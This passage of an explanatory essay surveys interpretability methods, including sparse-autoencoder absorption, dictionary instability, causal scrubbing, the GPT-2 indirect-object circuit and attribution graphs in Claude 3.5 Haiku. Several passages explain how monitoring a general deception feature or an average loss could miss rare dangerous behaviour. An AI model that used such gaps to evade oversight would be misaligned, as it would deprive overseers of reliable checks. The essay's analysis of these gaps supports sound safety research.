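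Splitting need not be a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate entries for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a small l. These are easy to understand, as is a single entry covering both. But nobody can say how many features a model has without choosing how finely to divide them. Chanin and colleagues also cite work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and broke an entry for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An entry that looks like a basic unit in a dictionary of one size may therefore be made of smaller parts.

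Absorption is a more serious problem, and the toy example shows how it arises. Whenever the network represents "short", it also represents "starts with S". If the dictionary's entry for "short" is replaced with one that points halfway between the two directions, the new entry can rebuild the activation (1, 1) almost perfectly on its own, and the loss falls from 0.38 to 0.27. The "starts with S" entry still handles other words beginning with S. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which that entry stays inactive on "short". It would not do so if the network sometimes represented "short" without "starts with S", because the merged entry would rebuild those activations badly.

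Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features and an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the two directions into one entry and left a gap in its coverage of the more general feature. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy.

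They then looked for it in real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, a small model for which Google DeepMind has published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 entries per layer. They used the first letters of tokens because the right answer is always known. One entry looked like a good detector for "starts with S", scoring 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But it was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell. A different entry, which responds to variants of "short", pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as the main entry, but about five times as strong on "short", so it supplied roughly the same amount of information about the letter.

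An ablation confirmed that the model used this information. Removing the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the entry that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest made no significant difference. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones for two other models, and no SAE matched a simple probe at identifying first letters.

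Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and a single other entry dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several other entries together represent the feature.

Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries, which is a problem for listing features. Adding entries captures rarer concepts, but it also gives training more opportunities to create exceptions in the entries for general concepts. For example, a larger dictionary may have an entry for every London borough but a less reliable entry for London itself.

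### Different runs produce different dictionaries

If a model had one correct list of features, SAEs trained on it separately should converge on that list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both within about 45 degrees of its partner's.

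Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for Pythia-160m, a small language model, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that some entries would remain unique however many they added. Unshared entries were on average harder to interpret, but many had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that would belong on a complete list.

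These percentages do not apply directly to Sonnet. They come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries on each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. SAEs trained with a penalty, like Sonnet's, agreed more closely between runs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had also found more than 90 per cent of entries in common. However, agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and the largest Sonnet dictionary has 256 times as many entries as the largest in this study.

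Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the unshared entries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and estimated the chance that each entry would reappear in another run, which averaged about 75 per cent. About half the entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Training on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8 per cent unstable. SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable entries, but at similar sparsity they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs.

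Removing unstable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one because the unstable entries were active less often. The descriptions of unstable entries also tended to concern fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of the unstable entries arise because several lists can describe the same thing equally well, rather than from noise. Any two different directions in a plane are enough to specify every point in it, so separate runs can produce different pairs that work equally well. In a simulation, they placed 80 features in unrelated directions and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each of the other 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing.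 In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space, though the researchers do not claim that this explains all of them.

Some concepts may, by their nature, have no single best division into features. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied represents a number as a position on a circle. A dictionary of fixed directions has to divide that circle into parts, and no division is better than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that concepts with several dimensions permit several valid SAE descriptions, so runs should be expected to disagree. Templeton and colleagues had also thought it plausible that Sonnet has such concepts.

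If this is right, researchers could try to list regions instead of single directions. But in GPT-2, the unstable entries occupy a region with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and agreement on such a large region reveals little about which concepts it contains.

There are ways to make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the entries most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary of the same size and had far fewer unstable entries. They also describe a 2025 method by Fel and colleagues that improves consistency by tying entries to examples in the data. The pooled dictionary is more reliable but not more complete, because it leaves out entries that rarely recur, which tend to be the ones that are seldom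 active.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well, but most entries did not reappear from one training run to the next. Repeating the SAE training is therefore a useful check on a list whose labels all look convincing.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

These comparisons cover only what the dictionaries contain, but an SAE's error, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, may also hold features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this error looks like random noise. Using a linear function of the original activation, they could predict about half of the error itself and over 90 per cent of its size. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

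Errors this regular are unlikely to be just noise. They could come partly from the SAE, since effects such as shrinkage make its reconstructions predictably too weak. According to Engels and colleagues, the half of the error that the formula cannot predict may be different in kind. Improving the choice of active entries reduced that half very slightly, and using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. Sonnet's dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, so they could have missed many features.

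### Using an incomplete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues never claimed that their list was complete, but argued that it was still useful. An SAE only has to be trained once, and a researcher can then usually find relevant features with one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe needs a new set of examples for every concept. An SAE can also reveal features nobody thought to look for. In one conversation, Sonnet wrote that it had forgotten a word, and the researchers found that a feature for internal conflict was active. When they amplified the feature, Sonnet gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget information.

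Templeton and colleagues also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find certain features. They could not interpret any of the probes' directions from the text that activated them, and steering with most of them did not work. They warn that this does not show probes are worse in general. Researchers normally train probes on far more data, and a comparison on practical tasks would have to allow for that.

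For these purposes, a missing entry is only a missed opportunity. A claim that something dangerous is absent is much harder to support. If an auditor searches the largest Sonnet dictionary for a feature for a particular weapon and finds nothing, Sonnet may contain no information about the weapon. But the weapon may also be too rare in the training text to have its own entry. Or Sonnet may represent it through a combination of more general features, in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or in another layer.

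Sonnet could name every London borough, but the search found no feature for about 40 per cent of them. If dangerous concepts were equally easy to find, an auditor who began with even odds that Sonnet represented the weapon should lower that probability only to about 29 per cent after finding nothing. For a concept much rarer than a London borough, finding nothing would hardly change the probability.

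Templeton and colleagues offer some grounds for optimism about rare cases. Their features often responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for instance, was active on general discussion of them and on vulnerable code. The features also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. A dictionary trained on general discussion of a danger might therefore detect specific forms of it that never appeared in the SAE's training data. Absorption weakens this hope, because the general entry can be inactive on specific cases that have an entry of their own. An auditor who monitored only the general entry for deception could miss those cases.

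Finding a feature for something dangerous does not by itself show that a model will behave dangerously. Sonnet's dictionary contains features related to biological weapons, lying and the pursuit of power, but a model trained on a wide range of text would probably represent all of these. Templeton and colleagues point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They consider it more informative to ask when such features become active.

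Templeton and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether suppressing certain features could give high assurance that Claude will not help anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers would need to find every feature that could contribute to such help, including any that had absorbed part of a more general one, though not every feature in the model. A smaller dictionary trained on text about a single danger might come closer to finding them all. Whether it would work depends partly on whether features are missing because a concept is rare in the SAE's training data or because it is rare in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two, since they trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data. Even if the smaller dictionary worked, researchers would have to know which danger to look for, which a complete list was supposed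 to make unnecessary.

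## How much of a model's loss an explanation accounts for

An incomplete dictionary of features may still preserve most of the information a model needs to predict text. Researchers can check this by substituting the dictionary's reconstructions for the model's own activations, running the model on ordinary text and seeing how much its loss rises. The usual score is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation substituted) / (baseline loss − original loss)

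The baseline is the model's loss when researchers remove the part under study and put nothing informative in its place. An explanation scores 100 per cent if it works as well as the original part, and zero if the loss is no better than the baseline. The score can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 2.5 when an explanation replaces the part of the model it describes. If removing that part raises the loss to 12, the explanation recovers (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2.0), or 95 per cent, of the loss. If the researchers remove the part more gently, perhaps by fixing it at its average activation, the baseline might be only 6, and the same explanation recovers (6 − 2.5)/(6 − 2.0), or 87.5 per cent. In both cases, the substitution lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from about 13.5 per cent to 8.2 per cent. A baseline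 of 12 is also worse than the loss of 10.8 that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would get by giving every token the same probability, so an explanation can beat it without capturing anything about language.

### Causal scrubbing

Unlike an SAE, a claim such as "this head looks for repeated words" doesn't supply numbers to substitute into the model. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a way to test such claims. Redwood wanted a check that would run automatically on almost any hypothesis. Until then, researchers had mostly devised a new test for each result and judged the outcome themselves.

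The method rests on the fact that a hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations are interchangeable. If a neuron records only whether a sentence is a question, then swapping in its activation from any other question should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits at once:

1. State the hypothesis as a diagram showing which parts of the network matter, what each one computes and which other parts it depends on.
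2. Choose an input and work backwards from the network's output. Wherever a part matters, take its activation from a random input on which, according to the hypothesis, it would compute the same thing.
3. Wherever a part does not matter, take its activation from any random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with the original.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C does nothing relevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), D's output should be yes, so the procedure picks another input for which the answer is yes, such as (1, 9, 2). The first number there is low, so A's activation comes from an input with a low first number, such as (2, 7, 5), after the 7 and the 5 are replaced with random numbers,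 because they shouldn't affect A. The second number is high, so B's activation comes from an input with a high second number. C's activation can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output yes as reliably as before, even though these activations come from unrelated inputs.

Redwood uses activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because calling a component irrelevant means that it carries no information that matters for this behaviour, not that the network would work without it. An activation from another real input has a normal size and varies normally, but is unrelated to the current input.

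### Refining an account of induction heads

Redwood's main demonstration concerned induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, the name "Dursley" might be split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed it the first time and copies it.

In the standard account, this takes two steps. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, marks the first "ley" with the information that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to a position with that mark and copies the token there. The query should therefore depend only on the current token, and the key only on the previous-token head. The value, which is the information the head copies, should depend only on the token at the position it attends to.

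*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers measured the model's loss on web text cut off after tokens where induction is often helpful. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed unrelated text to the two induction heads. Each score is a share of the 0.053 difference between these losses.

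Scrubbing the value alone recovered 90 per cent of that difference, the key 79 per cent and the query 51 per cent. With all three scrubbed together, the standard account recovered only 35 per cent. The researchers then revised it four times:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
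| 2. Queries and keys also use the token before those, making three in all | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but with the previous-token head and three others left unscrubbed in the queries and keys | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but in the queries those three others act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The second revision allowed an induction head to respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. The third raised the score to 91 per cent, but mostly by claiming less, since it left four heads free to do whatever they normally do. The researchers had noticed that three of these heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the token itself. The fourth revision made this observation a testable claim, and they preferred it despite its lower score.

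A hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no informative swaps and always scores 100 per cent. A score therefore needs to come with some account of how specific the hypothesis is, which causal scrubbing does not measure. Causal scrubbing was still useful here, because it exposed a large gap in a plausible explanation and indicated which changes closed it. Some of the researchers behind the standard account guessed the score roughly correctly when the Redwood team described the first experiment to them.

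Redwood's follow-up work further refined the account of induction heads with a related technique that tests individual paths through a network. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) described the technique and noted that the field still had no agreed way to evaluate claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

A second Redwood experiment shows how much the choice of baseline can inflate an explanation's score. A small transformer had learned to judge whether the brackets in a string were balanced, with a loss of 0.0003. The team's most detailed hypothesis recovered 72 per cent of the loss, measured against a baseline of 4.30 from shuffling the network's answers among the strings. But the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. Only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave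 "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of 0.57. Measured against that baseline, the hypothesis would recover about −113 per cent of the loss.

Redwood's researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The network is extremely confident, so each wrong answer adds a great deal to the loss, and they expected that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this view some support. The scrubbed network was right on 82 per cent of strings, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". This improvement is real but much less impressive than a score of 72 per cent suggests.

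### The GPT-4 autoencoder

The same problem arises with dictionaries for large models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4, then the company's leading model. The activations came from five-sixths of the way through the network, and training used 40 billion tokens of text. Only 7 per cent of the entries were dead, compared with 65 per cent in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

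When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, they recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. They gave this figure only in a footnote, because they thought the baseline, which sets the residual stream to zero, made it misleading. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so setting it to zero does so much damage that even a poor explanation scores well by comparison.

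*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* prefers to measure loss by the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When an autoencoder's reconstructions replaced some of GPT-4's activations, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, also puts the figure at roughly a tenth.

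Both figures can be right because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a loss of 2.0, that zeroing its residual stream raises this to 12, and that each tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2:

| Training compute | Loss | Equivalent loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 2.0 | 100% |
| One tenth | 2.2 | 98% |
| One hundredth | 2.4 | 96% |
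| One thousandth | 2.6 | 94% |

On these numbers, an explanation could score 94 per cent while reducing the model's performance to that of one trained with a thousandth of the compute. Much of the drop in loss from 12 to 2.6 would come from things that even weak models learn, such as grammar and common phrases. The abilities that distinguish a leading model from its predecessors would depend mostly on the last few tenths of a point.

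Training compute is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, so the figure doesn't show which of GPT-4's abilities the SAE damaged. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They replaced the activations at a single point in the network, whereas an explanation of the whole model would need to cover every layer, and errors could accumulate from one layer to the next.

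Neither figure measures how much of GPT-4 anyone understands. The substitution uses the SAE's reconstruction whether or not a person can interpret the dictionary's entries, and Gao and colleagues found that many activations in the GPT-4 dictionary did not fit a clear meaning. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation vector could in principle reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

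They therefore tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. For each entry in the dictionary, an automatic procedure searched for short patterns of tokens, some with gaps that any token could fill, that predicted when the entry would be active. The researchers then ran the model with activations calculated from these patterns instead of the SAE's own. This tests the written explanations and the dictionary together, and it penalises both missed cases and false matches. The explanations accounted for more of GPT-2's performance than would a table of which token tends to follow which. This is a weak baseline, but the patterns were very simple, and richer explanations might do better.

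### What an average can hide

Even with a sensible baseline, loss recovered is calculated from average loss, so errors on different inputs can cancel. Suppose a model's loss is 1 on one input and 3 on another, and substituting an explanation swaps the two losses. The average is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss despite getting the loss wrong on both inputs.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose mechanisms were already known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried all 24 hypotheses about that order. The scores got worse as the hypothesis departed further from the truth, as they should. With other programs, however, false hypotheses recovered the full loss because scrubbing improved the results on some inputs and worsened them on others. This happened mainly when the original program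 was itself imperfect, as language models always are because nobody can predict every next word.

Redwood had described how something similar could happen in real networks. A model may use a shortcut that works only in some situations and have another component that suppresses it elsewhere. On inputs where the shortcut works, the suppression only does harm. An explanation that leaves out the suppression will therefore make the model look better than it is, which can hide the damage from also leaving out something useful.

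One remedy is to compare the model's behaviour with and without the explanation on each input separately. Several readers of *Practical pitfalls* suggested this, and some Redwood researchers had begun to do it. But the explanation then also has to reproduce the noise in the model's behaviour on each input, such as interference between overlapping features. An explanation of why the model usually succeeds can leave that noise out. This is reasonable if the purpose is to predict whether the model will do equally well on new data, but not if the purpose is to find out what the model might do in a particular case.

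Comparing outputs one by one would not catch every omission either. If two components do the same job and a third cancels one of them, an explanation that mentions only one component will match every output. A stricter test would use the worst set of swaps the hypothesis allows instead of a random set, much as Gross and colleagues' proofs give unexplained components their most damaging values. This would remove the cancellation, but the score would then be a poorer measure of how wrong the hypothesis is.

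Causal scrubbing can also pass an explanation that describes a result correctly but not the method that produces it. In another test from *Practical pitfalls*, a program compared two positive numbers by checking which had the smaller reciprocal. The hypothesis that it compared the numbers directly passed perfectly, because the two methods always agree. A more detailed hypothesis, with a claim about each intermediate step, could have failed. Methods that agree on the test data may give different results on other inputs, which is why *Practical pitfalls* calls an interpretation "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

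The average loss can hide an explanation's failures, which matters most for behaviour that is rare and dangerous. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and an explanation misses this, adding 10 to the loss each time. The average loss would rise by 0.00001. With an original loss of 2 and a baseline of 12, loss recovered would fall by 0.0001 percentage points. Researchers could measure the loss just on text where the behaviour occurs, as Redwood did for induction, but only if they already know about the behaviour and have examples of it.

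### Whether the number is worth having

The developers of causal scrubbing came to doubt that they could interpret its scores. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that their biggest regret about the research was having thought they could. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the scores they obtained were lower. Those explanations seemed as though they could plausibly be either good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

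In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, regarded the work as a set of negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to stop working on it. He doubted that anyone would produce highly faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones. He still thought the score was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He believed other researchers had not adopted it partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the score had worked fairly well on small models, where explanations such as the circular account of modular addition had held up.

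Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience with SAEs, on which it spent much of 2024. The team found designs that recovered more of the loss at a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable but seemed out of reach, and the team did not know how low the error needed to be otherwise, or what a given error implied about what SAEs could do. It later judged that reducing this error was not a good research target because it could see no clear connection between the error and any safety goal.

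This objection is hard to answer if loss recovered is supposed to show that researchers understand a model well enough for some purpose. It has less force when the score is used to compare explanations of the same behaviour, with the same baseline and a similar level of detail. Researchers could see that the standard account of induction, which recovered 35 per cent of the loss, was missing something and that the revisions captured more, without first deciding what the explanation would be useful for.

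Another advantage of loss is that a computer can calculate it for any part of a language model, on any text, without labels or a specially designed task. Redwood hoped this would let researchers, or other AI systems, search through many explanations automatically. The developer who regretted trusting the scores still thought they could be useful in such a search, provided that researchers then judged the best-scoring explanations on a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Companies already develop language models this way, training them to predict text because that is easy to score, then evaluating them on the abilities they want.

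Some recent measures are meant to correct particular weaknesses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights, for instance, guards against vague explanations, because claiming that a weight matters everywhere isn't enough to pass.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of explanations as simpler algorithms that remain faithful to a network's detailed workings. Earlier tests from Geiger's group included swaps that should change the network's answer, and checked whether it changed as the explanation predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the network's behaviour. Predicting a specific change tests more directly whether the explanation has identified the right mechanism, but a swap that deliberately disrupts the behaviour may also put the network in a state it would never normally reach.

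Several explanations may score almost equally well. *ScrubID* proposes a set of checks on claims about circuits to address this. It collects circuits that score close to the best and measures how much they disagree, how consistently repeated searches find the same ones, and whether they conflict over which components are necessary. If they disagree widely, a high score for one circuit is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

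## Circuits that explain single behaviours

Averaging over all kinds of text makes it hard to see what an explanation has missed. Under a narrower criterion, an explanation succeeds if it correctly describes how a model does one thing, even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. Researchers pick a behaviour, look for the circuit that produces it and test whether the circuit works as they think it does.

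### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper set out to explain how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the natural next word, "Mary" (the indirect object), rather than "John" (the subject).

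"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The paper measured the strength of this preference with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

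A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 attention heads. In the example, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads get the same information indirectly, from the mark that previous-token heads left on the next word, "went".
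2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads recorded there. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to "John".
3. The name mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but, along one route, replaced a head's contribution with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the route had carried information about which name to choose. Using this technique, called path patching, they first found the name movers, then the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on. They also checked what each group of heads does. When they simulated a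 name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

Some heads did not fit the simple algorithm. A few lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The researchers selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

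### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three tests for a circuit. *F*(*M*) is the model's average logit difference, and *F*(*C*) is the circuit's, measured with every head outside the circuit fixed at its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names. Those averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but carry no information about which name to choose.

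A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. If a researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit *C* and the model *M*, the circuit fails but the model still works because it has the other mechanism. The test for completeness therefore requires |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| to be small for every set *K* of components in the circuit, where ∖*K* means "with *K* removed".

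Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model, then measured the gap between the two logit differences. The circuit's 26 heads form more than 67 million sets, so they tested only random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search for the largest gap. The random sets and whole classes produced only small gaps. The search produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something important. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say why those combinations mattered.

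A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. For each head, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that removing the head after *K* noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Removing *K* first is necessary because a backup head can hide what a head contributes. Removing each head in this way changed performance by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

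A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, making it more faithful than the circuit the researchers preferred. But removing random sets of heads showed that it was much less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

According to the explanation, the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found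 these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained, even though the model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first layer.

### One prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace a model's intermediate steps on a single prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. A companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

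The method starts with a replacement model, which uses features in place of MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million for Haiku. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute, and one feature can contribute to the output of several layers. For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the real model and add error terms to make up the difference between the two models. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, which gives an attribution graph. They remove the graph's minor parts and manually group features with related meanings.

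One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. The longer one ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as in Amodei's description of this circuit.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote saying a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any damage can stop a model from saying "Austin", but few changes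 would make it say "Sacramento".

Other agreements between the graph and experiments are weaker evidence. The researchers hold part of the network at fixed values while they intervene, which guarantees that some effects in the earlier layers will match the graph. In later layers, the graph may contain indirect effects that do not exist in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

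In another case, the method overturned the researchers' guess that Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and finds a rhyme only at the end. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these planned words changed the ending, but only when the change was made at the line break. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

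Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own impression. A failure could mean that the tool missed the mechanism or that no simple one exists. The published examples come from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The final diagrams also depend on subjective decisions about what to group and what to leave out.

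Attribution graphs also leave attention patterns unexplained, because they copy them from the original model. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph would not explain why certain heads attend to "Mary", which is what most of the GPT-2 circuit explains. The GPT-2 study, in turn, leaves out most of what the MLPs do.

### How the choice of test changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They identified six choices, including what to substitute for an activation, whether to do so at every token, and whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them. They retested published circuits, including the one for indirect objects,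 and found that the scores were highly sensitive to such choices.

For example, Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of particular connections between heads, but their test replaced whole heads, which left every connection among the 26 heads intact, including any the explanation does not mention. Replacing individual connections is a stricter test. A researcher can also start from a sentence with the wrong names and restore only the circuit's normal activations. This is not equivalent to removing everything outside the circuit, because the restored information can travel along connections the circuit does not contain.

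Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing an activation with its average over similar sentences removes only what varies among them, so the circuit need not account for anything those sentences share. A score such as 87 per cent therefore depends on the ablation as well as the circuit.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic method searched GPT-2 for a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's connections, using only sentences that name the indirect object first, as in "Mary and John". The circuit's faithfulness was −0.12 on sentences of that kind and 0.20 on sentences with the names in the opposite order. A circuit found using the second kind of sentence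 also scored higher on that kind. In this experiment, the choice of test sentences affected the score more than the choice of search sentences did.

Even if researchers agreed on a test, more than one explanation could pass it. Méloux and colleagues found many error-free circuits in their XOR network, and even for a single circuit they found several ways of assigning logical meanings to its neurons that were all consistent with its behaviour.

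Two explanations can differ without conflicting, as when one lists the heads involved and the other describes the algorithm they carry out. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or its location. The explanations they found for XOR are incompatible in this sense. Finding a faithful circuit therefore shows that certain components are enough to produce a behaviour under a particular ablation. It takes more evidence to show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

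### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, substitute inputs and scoring so that methods can be compared fairly. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, plus one that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

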